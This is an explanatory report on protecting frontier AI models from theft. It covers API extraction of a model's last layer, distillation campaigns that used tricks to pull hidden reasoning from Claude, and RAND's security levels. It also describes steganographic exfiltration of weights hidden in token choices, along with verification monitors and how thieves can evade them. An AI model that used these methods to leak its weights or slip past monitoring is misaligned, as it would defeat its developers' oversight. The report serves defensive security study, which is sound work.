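Recovering the last layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team paid $200 and $800 to find the width alone, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI, which had given permission for the tests, confirmed that the widths were exact.

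Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The team proposed forbidding customers from adjusting scores and viewing probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. They also proposed a stricter fix, which replaces the score adjustments with a list of tokens that the model may not use. Hiding the probabilities isn't enough by itself, because an attacker can find a token's score by raising it in small steps until the model picks that token.

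The researchers saw no obvious way to extract more than the last layer, and no immediate practical use for that layer. A rival who wants a working model gets far more from distillation.

### How distillers use the answers

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

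The stronger model can also help train the weaker one by writing practice problems, cleaning up training data, or grading the weaker model's attempts so that reinforcement learning rewards the better ones.

Distillers particularly want reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer. A trace shows how to reach an answer, so a student model can learn more from it than from the answer alone. Developers of closed models usually hide the full trace for this reason, and much of their contest with distillers is over whether distillers can recover it.

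### The campaigns that developers allege

OpenAI has complained publicly about distillation by other companies since early 2025. The first detailed figures came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers mostly targeted coding, the use of software tools, and reasoning through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and rewrite politically sensitive queries so they would be safe under Chinese censorship.

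Anthropic detected MiniMax's data collection while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so the table also shows a daily average, which treats May to July as 92 days.

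| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million, twelve times the February figure. Distillation may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

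The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a company learned. The Shanghai researchers got their training set from about 5,000 answers. In most of the exchanges that Anthropic counted for Zhipu in one ten-day period, Zhipu was only cleaning up material it had already collected.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also used Claude to serve their own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days, presented Claude's answers to its customers as coming from its own Kimi models, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. One of these customers, probably connected to the Chinese military, was analyzing footage of a single person from hundreds of surveillance cameras. If the account is right, Moonshot passed this data to an American company without the customer's knowledge.

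### Buying other people's conversations

A company can also train on a model's answers without querying the model itself. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts from data vendors. Apps and routing services that connect people to Claude had logged their users' conversations and sold them.

Many of the sellers run "transfer stations", services that resell access to American models in countries where the developers don't offer it. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* cites research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, which found them operating openly on Taobao, GitHub and Telegram and selling access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Selling logs may help pay for these discounts, and so may the stolen credit cards and API keys that some of the services use. Anthropic believes that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell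 company. The reseller offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's.

### What the evidence supports

Anthropic says it identified the companies behind the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Some of the details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These are sensible grounds, but the records are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

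The US government has since made similar accusations. In an April memo, the White House alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns based mainly in China. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. It named six Chinese companies and listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). These statements lend some support to the developers' accusations, although the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' data.

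China's embassy in the US called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. At a private meeting in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to a US official quoted by The Straits Times. They made no concrete commitments.

The best public evidence comes from Chinese researchers. For the same article, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents, and found that the use of American models' answers had spread from university experiments into industry. In a 2025 paper, for instance, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. The documents show that distillation is common and that some researchers do it openly. They don't confirm the reports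 of fake-account networks, which come from the American companies and agencies.

Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* acknowledges that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of its Kimi K3 model's ability came from distillation. When Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, its ability alarmed officials in Washington. Two of them, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, described distillation by Moonshot and other Chinese companies as stealing. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3 had improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Anthropic's count for Moonshot covers the months around the release, so the timing fits the accusation, but both explanations could be partly true.

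### Five defenses and how distillers get around them

**Query limits.** A developer can cap how much each account may use the model, but distillers spread their requests over so many accounts that a cap low enough to stop them would also drive away honest customers. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account in total, which many honest customers would exceed. Alibaba's campaign was more conspicuous, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each, but a busy programming agent can also send hundreds of requests a day.

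**Hiding the reasoning.** Claude gives users a summary of its reasoning, and its API returns a coded reference to the full version. Distillers have tried many ways to get the full reasoning. According to Anthropic, Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning as part of the answer by adding an instruction to every request. Another company asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded references and had Claude turn them back into text in a new session. One company tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, then ran a larger campaign with the few that worked.

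Outside researchers found a similar weakness. The Stack reports that they recovered hidden reasoning from proprietary models by passing it to a weaker model without the newer protections. One of them, Joachim Schaeffer, cautioned that their observations about open-weight models were not proof of copying.

Anthropic responded with "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the model's reasoning. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) adds that the company strengthened the isolation between its older and newer models. Despite these changes, a distiller can still collect the models' final answers.

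**Detecting coordinated accounts.** A single request for careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of near-identical ones from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. Shared payment methods and synchronized timing help to link the accounts. Resellers hide distillation traffic by mixing it with requests from unrelated customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had used, Alibaba switched to a second group. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organization behind the accounts and act against all its accounts together. It also requires suspicious users to prove their identity.

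None of this helps with purchased logs.

**Marking outputs.** A developer can slightly bias a model's choice of words so that its text contains a statistical pattern, called a watermark, which only someone with the right key can detect. A student model trained on enough marked text may reproduce the pattern, revealing where its training data came from. This could help in a dispute over purchased logs, where there are no suspicious accounts to trace. But a watermark doesn't prevent copying, and a distiller can weaken it by having another model paraphrase the answers. A distiller who uses the stronger model only to grade answers may copy very little marked text.

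Anthropic is also developing changes that would make its models' answers less useful for training copies without making the answers worse for customers. This is difficult because clear, complete answers are useful both to customers and for training copies.

**Sharing indicators.** Developers can tell each other which accounts, addresses and resellers distillers use. This is useful because the networks overlap. Some accounts in Alibaba's second group, for example, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The White House plans to share its own information with American AI companies. However, shared indicators go out of date quickly because a reseller can get new addresses and accounts.

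If only one developer improves its defenses, copiers may just switch to less protected models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5 but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards got in the way. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

### What the copy has and lacks

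Unlike a thief who has the weights, a distiller must already have a capable model and needs computing power to train it. The trained model usually has some of the original's skills, especially those the collected answers demonstrate, but not its full range.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that anti-distillation measures mainly affect post-training, in which a developer improves an existing model for particular tasks. The measures therefore matter most for the smaller releases between flagship models. Building a new flagship requires a large pre-training run, which copied answers can't replace.

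Developers who distill also depend on someone else's progress. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for the next advance from abroad. Kratsios argued in his April memo that the copied abilities may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

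A distilled model, like stolen weights, comes without the original developer's classifiers, account checks and monitoring. Refusals might carry over if the training data included them, but a distiller has good reason to remove those examples from the data. The company that trains the copy can still add safeguards of its own.

Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects. It attributes this to the copy acquiring general reasoning ability, which improves performance on nearly every task. This makes refusals and filters in the original model less effective at keeping dangerous abilities out of a copy than they first appear. However, Anthropic gives no figures for the effect, and the finding supports its case for government action,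 so independent tests would be valuable.

### Theft, competition or a security problem

Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, so a customer who does this without permission may be breaking a contract. Paying with stolen cards or using someone else's API keys is wrong whatever the customer does with the answers. It is less clear whether a company that pays for answers and trains on them has stolen anything.

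People who call distillation theft argue that the distiller benefits from expensive research that someone else paid for. Tom's Hardware responds that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic arguably trained their own models on illicitly obtained material, such as pirated books. It also cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used other developers' models, including one of Moonshot's, to generate early training data. This makes it harder to argue that training on someone else's output is always theft, though it doesn't excuse fraud.

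People also disagree about how much distillation affects competition. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up so far. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese developers have asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organized collection begins.

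Transformer argues that the US should worry about security rather than fairness. Chinese companies often publish their weights, so anyone could obtain abilities copied from a closed model, and Transformer considers these companies' safety practices much worse. On this view, it matters little whether the distiller paid for the answers. But the concern applies equally to a dangerous model that a company developed by itself, and stopping distillation would not prevent that.

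### Sanctions and chip controls

The US government can restrict American exports to a company by putting it on the Entity List. In July, Bessent said that such listings and other sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, large-scale distillation. According to Zhou, the US had listed no company for such distillation as of mid-October. Collins (2026) reports in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that officials had considered listing DeepSeek earlier in the year over its alleged help to China's military and intelligence services, but held back to avoid raising tensions with China.

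Sanctions might deter a company that wants American customers. But they are hard to match to the offense when nobody can tell how much of a model came from distillation, and the government would have to prove, or at least be confident about, who was behind the accounts.

Limits on advanced chips don't depend on settling either question. Anthropic argues that these limits restrict both the training of new models and large-scale distillation. They probably restrict distillation less, since some useful distillation needs only a few thousand answers and modest training. Chip shortages also make distillation more attractive, because it saves computing power. Transformer prefers chip controls to sanctions and cites leaked remarks by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000.

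A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extended the controls to companies that rent out large amounts of advanced computing power from overseas data centers to Chinese customers. Some operators that already do so must get permission by February 17, 2027 to continue. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it completely loses access to this rented computing power, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

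The same article contains the first sign that defenses against distillation are slowing a developer down. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and one unnamed source attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards at the American companies. The source also expected the new chip rule to delay the model further. That week Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model, and said it performed as well as models about three to four times its size.

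## Protecting the weights from theft

Unlike a distiller, a thief who takes the weights gets all the model's abilities and pays only for the computing power to run it. The US research organization RAND (2024) put this cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens for the models of the time. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced a scale of attackers and a matching scale of defenses, and later standards build on both.

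### Routes, attackers and levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 routes to a model's weights in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, using stolen or guessed credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system. The other five are attacks specific to AI (including extraction and distillation), unusual ways into data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence (getting people to help).

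A strong defense against one category of attack does not protect against the others. For example, a bribed technician can still steal the weights from a company whose software has no security flaws.

RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top operations of the most capable states). Security levels SL1 to SL5 describe defenses that should stop attackers at the OC level with the same number. To connect the two scales, the experts scored each attack route for each kind of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). The score is an estimate of how likely a single operation using that route is to succeed against an average technology company with basic defenses.

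RAND then placed the defenses against each route in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. For example, if a route scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, the defenses against it would belong in SL3, because the route first becomes feasible at OC3. Eight of the actual routes scored 1 for OC1 through OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company defending only against criminals can ignore them.

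The scores are approximate. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND combined their answers into a rough central estimate, then adjusted the levels over further rounds of discussion. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed about states. RAND also suspects that the scores understate what states can do, because most of states' best operations never become public.

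| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, access controls and logs, two-step login | No requirement |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security tests, a response team on call day and night | No requirement |
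| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider program | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Separate hardware for the weights, physical limits on output, confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation or sealed special-purpose devices, no one ever alone with the system | 8 |

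A layer counts as independent only if the experts believe it would hold after every other layer had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails if any one layer does. The number of layers rises so steeply because states have large stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. A single zero-day can defeat one layer without warning.

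Higher security levels also need more staff. For SL3, RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company, whichever is larger, and for SL4, about 100 people.

### Why insiders enter at SL3

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 covers them because RAND grouped them with crime syndicates and industrial spies in OC3. These attackers work in different ways, but RAND judged that defending against each requires a similar investment.

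Many of the same measures work against both hackers and dishonest employees. A hacker who controls an engineer's laptop can do whatever the engineer can, so limiting what a dishonest engineer could steal limits the hacker too. From SL3 upward, a company has to plan for an attacker who already has some access.

The best-known losses of model weights involved Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French developer Mistral. RAND cites these as one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In both cases the weights got out through people who had received them legitimately, which may be why the International AI Safety Report could still state that there were no known confirmed thefts.

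Recruiting an insider is easier than it sounds, because a foreign agent can hide who they work for. RAND points out that the agent can pose as someone who shares the employee's goals, such as a campaigner with a plan to slow AI down if the employee thinks it is advancing too fast. States can also threaten an employee's family, or train candidates for years before they apply for a job.

### Few copies and narrow interfaces

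At SL2, researchers may still copy the weights from one company server to another. A forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server could be stolen however well the others are protected, so at SL3 the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, for example one each for training, research and serving customers. Every new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, and RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies.

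The company then has to let its staff use the weights without reading them. Suppose an engineer wants to know why a model makes arithmetic mistakes. Ordinarily she would load the weights onto a machine, and nothing would stop her from copying the file. Under SL3 she has three options:

1. **Fixed functions.** She sends text to the model and gets text back, or uses an approved function for fine-tuning. The security team has checked that nobody can easily use these functions to reconstruct the weights.
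2. **Her own code with little output.** She uploads any program she likes to a server that holds the weights, but only a small amount of data can come back out.
3. **A sealed room.** She runs any program and sees all the results on a computer with no network connection, in a room where guards stop people from carrying storage devices in or out.

Checking a function takes more than making sure it doesn't copy the file. Even if a function returns only one weight at a time, a program could call it a trillion times to copy all the weights. The sealed room avoids this problem because people can leave with very little in their heads or on paper, but it is expensive and few people can use it at once.

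RAND would limit the second option to 100 people and the third to 50. Its experts disagreed strongly about such numbers. Some said the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is in the low tens, while others thought so small a group was unnecessary or unworkable. Good interfaces make this disagreement less important, because a researcher who can only send in questions and read short answers poses much less risk than one who has the weights.

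### Approval by several people and insider programs

SL3 requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, such as the code of the interfaces. Suppose 20 people can approve changes and each has a 1% chance per year of falling under an attacker's control. The chance that an attacker controls at least one of them is about 18%, and the chance of controlling at least two is about 1.7%.

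This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which they often aren't. An attacker who has broken into one engineer's laptop may use the same flaw to break into another's, then propose a malicious change from one and approve it from the other overnight. SL4 therefore adds a waiting period, for instance 24 hours, so that other people have time to notice the change and block it. The rule also fails if the software has a way around it, such as an emergency override.

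An insider threat program is meant to help a company notice trouble earlier. At SL3, the company checks every employee's background and rescreens those with access to the weights every six months. It tells staff that it monitors their use of the weights, partly to deter theft, and trains them to report suspicious behavior. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of the cases, someone had noticed worrying behavior or a change in behavior before the arrest.

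That figure supports a reporting system but doesn't measure how many innocent employees also seemed to behave oddly. Insider theft is rare, so most reports will concern people who have done nothing wrong. SL4 nevertheless calls for closer monitoring and occasional integrity tests of employees. At SL5 the company also gives bodyguards and counterintelligence support to people who handle sensitive material, because criminals or foreign agents might threaten them.

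### Limiting how much data can leave

The size of the weights gives defenders an advantage that most owners of secrets lack. A thief can photograph a password or memorize a formula, but a frontier model takes up terabytes. If the connection out of the building is slow enough, even a thief with full control of the servers needs a long time to copy the model out.

A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 TB. If no more than 10 GB a day can leave the servers, stealing the model takes 200 days. But a thief can compress each weight from 16 bits to 4 and keep a model that still works fairly well. This shrinks the file to 500 GB, which takes 50 days to steal.

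RAND warns that thieves may find further ways to reduce how much they need to steal. Many models contain separate groups of weights that specialize in different inputs, so a quarter of the file might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the file. The table applies different limits to the hypothetical model.

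| Limit on output | Full file (2 TB) | Compressed fourfold (500 GB) | Ten times smaller (200 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB a day | 200 days | 50 days | 20 days |
| 5% of the file's size per year, RAND's example for SL4 | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 1 GB a month for one researcher, RAND's example for SL3 | 167 years | 42 years | 17 years |
| The same quota for 50 researchers | 3.3 years | 10 months | 4 months |

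In the last row, one researcher's allowance is harmless, but 50 of them add up to 600 GB a year, or 30% of the hypothetical file. RAND suggests a total of less than 1% a year for the same kind of interface, so its two examples conflict for a model of this size. The limit on the total has to take priority over the individual quotas.

At SL3, the limit on data transfer applies only to some interfaces, and software can enforce it. At SL4, it applies to every connection and is enforced by hardware, such as cables that can't carry more data, so an attacker who takes over the software still can't raise the limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it very useful and nearly free of side effects, while others said it wouldn't work and would badly hamper legitimate use.

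Both sides may be right about different systems. In a research environment, most results are small, so a tight limit on outgoing data causes little trouble. But if a public service produces a trillion tokens a day at about four bytes each, it sends out 4 TB daily, enough for two full copies of the hypothetical model. Any limit loose enough to let customers receive their answers would also let the weights out.

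### Checking that answers are genuine

A thief who controls the servers would have to hide the weights when sending them to an accomplice, because a basic filter would detect long strings of numbers. The thief can hide the data in normal-looking answers, a technique called steganography. When several words fit equally well, the choice between them can encode data. If each token carried one hidden bit and the thief controlled every server, the hypothetical service would leak 125 GB a day, and the whole compressed model in four days.

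The defense proposed by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, relies on the fact that a model's choices aren't truly random. It works as follows:

1. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token.
2. The server picks one using numbers that it generates from a seed, a starting value. With the same seed and the same probabilities, an honest server always picks the same token.
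3. A separate, trusted server receives the prompt, the answer and the seed, and repeats the calculation.
4. If the answer contains tokens that an honest server would have been very unlikely to pick, the system raises an alarm.

The fourth step has to allow for legitimate differences. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how they group the work, so when two tokens are almost tied, an uncompromised server sometimes picks a different one than the trusted server would. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely each such difference is. Checking is typically three to ten times as fast as generating, because the trusted server can process a whole answer at once instead of token by token.

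Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it cut the amount of data a thief could hide undetected to less than 0.5%, making theft more than 200 times slower. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of about one. At the same ratio, the four days in the invented example would become more than two years.

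The paper gives two values for the false-alarm rate, 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction. Either would produce many false alarms in a service that answers millions of requests. The method also assumes that the thief hasn't taken over the trusted server, which needs its own copy of the weights, so there is another copy to guard.

Later work found a more basic weakness, which is that a thief can confine the hidden data to places where two tokens are almost tied, so that the deliberate differences look like rounding. According to *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), the 2025 approach can miss one kind of leak while flagging nearly every honest stream of answers. The paper concludes that a developer can monitor and slow this channel but can't completely close it, since a server has to return tokens to its customers. The 200-fold figure is therefore best read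 as a result against the attacks tested, on models much smaller than frontier models.

### Keeping the weights encrypted during use

Encryption protects weights on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Anyone who controls the machine at that moment can read them from its memory. Confidential computing closes this gap with a protected area inside the processor that the rest of the machine can't read:

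1. The chip proves its identity and shows which software it runs, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
2. The developer's system checks the proof and sends the weights in encrypted form.
3. The chip decrypts them inside the protected area, where only code that the developer has approved and signed can run.
4. Only the model's answer leaves the protected area.

With confidential computing, an administrator with full control of the server would see encrypted weights going in and answers coming out. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was a strategic next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology wasn't yet ready for production.

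*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps that remained in 2026 in how chips protect model weights. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection depends partly on a separate processor in the same machine. Manufacturers also don't promise protection against physical attacks, so it may fail against someone who can open the machine. Current chips also don't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks the weights.

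### Isolation

At SL4, the company keeps the weights on dedicated hardware, and every outside connection goes through a simple device that can pass on requests and answers but can't run arbitrary programs. The company also removes cameras, speakers and wireless parts, and keeps phones and laptops out of the area.

For SL5, RAND describes two alternatives. One, suited to training and research, is a network with no connection to the outside world, where several people must approve any removal of data. The other is for serving customers and borrows from hardware security modules, sealed devices that banks and internet companies use to store and use cryptographic keys without ever outputting them. A similar device for AI would hold the weights and process queries but be physically unable to output the weights. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device, and many design questions were open, such as how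 hundreds of them could work together on one model.

### Can a connected system resist a top state?

RAND doesn't believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice can currently protect a company's internet-connected system from a determined, capable state. A state can spend years on one target and reuse tools it has already paid for. Thiergart and colleagues describe a top operation as comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND also notes that the victims of past breaches include US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear program. If intelligence agencies can't always keep their own secrets, an AI company with thousands of employees and millions of customers probably can't either.

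RAND's claim covers only existing products, so sealed devices built for the purpose might change the answer. Defenders also don't have to keep every intruder out, because a model that takes five years to copy may be worthless by then. Slowing theft works best against a thief who wants the most advanced model, and less well against one who wants an ability that will still be dangerous in five years.

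The most direct defense against theft is to disconnect the system. Thiergart and colleagues forbid all outside network connections because they have in mind a company whose AI is close to automating AI research. They expect such a model to earn more through the company's own research than through sales to customers, so the company could afford not to sell access to it.

The argument still largely holds for any model that a company sells over the internet. If the company keeps one copy on an isolated network and serves another to the public, a thief would likely target the second. Isolation is also imperfect. RAND lists digital access to isolated networks as an attack route, and new training data still has to come in from outside.

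The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, and others said no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

### The SL3 standard of 2026

RAND's 2024 security levels were benchmarks for comparison, not a complete checklist for companies to follow. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) provides such a checklist for one level, with 262 security controls against 31 attack routes that organized criminals or insiders could realistically use. RAND designed the controls so that a company can introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

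The controls come from NIST Special Publication 800-53, a US government catalog that many organizations with high security needs already use. A company that follows the catalog can therefore see which controls it still has to add, and an outside auditor can check them in familiar terms. Under RAND's estimated timetable, a company that waits until a dangerous model is finished would have to guard it with weaker security for up to a year or delay using it.

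### The SL5 draft and what has to start early

Reaching SL5 takes far longer. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. This first version, dated March 2026, covers only the measures that companies must plan years ahead. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

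The design centers on "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the weights and the few programs that need them. Researchers work in a larger isolated network around the enclaves. Hardware between the two limits how much data can leave the enclaves. To move more than the limit allows, a company's staff have to carry the data on encrypted storage devices.

The limit works only if the model is much larger than the results researchers need from it, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. Automated research could break this assumption. In RAND's SL4 example, 100 GB a year could leave the enclave holding a hypothetical 2 TB model. At four bytes per token, that is about 68 million tokens a day, or the output of 16 AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second around the clock. A company that wanted thousands of agents would have to keep most of their text inside. The draft suggests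 removing the models' reasoning before answers leave the enclave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment for less capable models outside to carry out.

Several parts of the design need an early start:

- **Buildings.** The draft borrows from the US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. These call for continuous walls, shielding against radio signals and entrances with two interlocking doors. A company can't easily add them to a finished data center.
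- **Chips.** New security features take years to develop, so developers have to tell manufacturers what they need while the chips are still on the drawing board.
- **People.** The draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, with stricter vetting at each. Only those at the top level may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

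A private company may not be able to vet people well enough, because it has no access to intelligence files and limited legal power to investigate its employees. Thiergart and colleagues therefore leave open whether SL5 requires the government's help. They also don't know whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state. If the links can't, companies may be unable to train one model across several data centers.

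Incoming data is another unsolved problem, because text from the internet can contain hidden instructions or examples meant to corrupt a model. The draft requires the company to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it before use, but acknowledges that the best current screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

### The cost to research

Security slows research most where researchers are used to working freely. Popular software for debugging a model and studying its internals needs full access to the weights, so in its usual form it doesn't meet even the SL3 rules. At SL4, the common machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so much outside code. A company would have to secure them with great effort or build its own. Inside an SL5 enclave, nobody may write and run code interactively, and every program must pass testing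 and be digitally signed before it runs.

These are serious drawbacks for a company in a race, since a rival that accepts more risk can move faster. RAND found that the measures most damaging to productivity and company culture were also the most controversial among its experts. Yet its SL4 benchmark gives the security team a veto over product decisions and puts preventing leaks ahead of speed. A company is unlikely to accept that voluntarily unless its competitors do too or it believes a theft would end its lead anyway.

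Strict security rules also hinder safety work, because outside researchers and the company's own safety staff often need to look inside a model. Well-designed interfaces can reduce this harm. A sealed room that safety researchers can book, for example, protects the weights nearly as well as a ban on access and disrupts their work much less.

### Secrets that are smaller than the weights

Thieves may also want the methods that produced the model, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for training. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months because of better methods. A rival that stole two years of this progress could train an equally good model with about one eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report (Brass-Gershovich,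 Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how to protect these techniques and design ideas.

Research insights lack nearly everything that helps to protect weights. Some fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so a limit on outgoing data is useless for protecting them. They exist in documents, chat messages and the heads of researchers, who change jobs and speak at conferences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack routes, and the experts considered the ones that involve people highly feasible for every kind of attacker, including amateurs.

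The main defense is to divide up the knowledge so that each person and computer system has only the part they need. A researcher working on training data might not learn how another team made the model cheaper to run. If someone bribes or hacks that researcher, the loss is limited to one part. But dividing up the knowledge also makes it harder for scientists to combine ideas from different teams, which is often how they make progress.

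The report defines five levels for insights that correspond to those for weights. The first two consist mostly of good ordinary security, and the third adds formal classification of documents and stricter separation of networks. At the top two, a company may have to restrict remote work, travel and communication, which affects daily life far more than guarding servers does. A company also has to protect its weights before it can protect its insights, because the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

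A company might guard its weights against states and its insights only against ordinary professional hackers. That is defensible if misuse is the main worry, since a terrorist group can run a stolen model but can't do much with a better training method. However, it leaves the insights poorly protected against states that have the chips and researchers to use them.

### After a theft

RAND's 2024 report leaves out ways to limit the harm from a stolen model, except for incident response and reporting. A company's options depend mainly on how much the thief already has.

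If copying is still under way, the company can cut the connection. This is the best reason for a limit on output, even a loose one, because a security team has many chances to notice copying that takes 50 days and none if it takes a few minutes. A company can also place a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee uses and set an alarm for when anyone opens it, although RAND notes that many experts consider such decoys ineffective. If the thief has only an encrypted file, the company has to find out whether the keys are safe and replace or destroy any that the thief might still reach.

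Once someone has stolen a complete, readable copy of the weights, the developer can't delete it. The developer can still investigate how the thief got the weights, close that route and check whether the intruder is also inside other systems. From SL2 upward, RAND expects companies to report severe breaches to law enforcement and others concerned. Prompt reporting matters, but a company may hesitate because the news could hurt its reputation or share price.

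The government and other developers can then prepare for the thief to use the model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can give defenders free access to it and help them patch the most important systems first. If it can help with pathogens, DNA suppliers can tighten their checks. The police can seize hardware in their jurisdiction, and export controls can make it harder to run the model for many users at once. These measures don't stop a state from using a single copy in its own data center.

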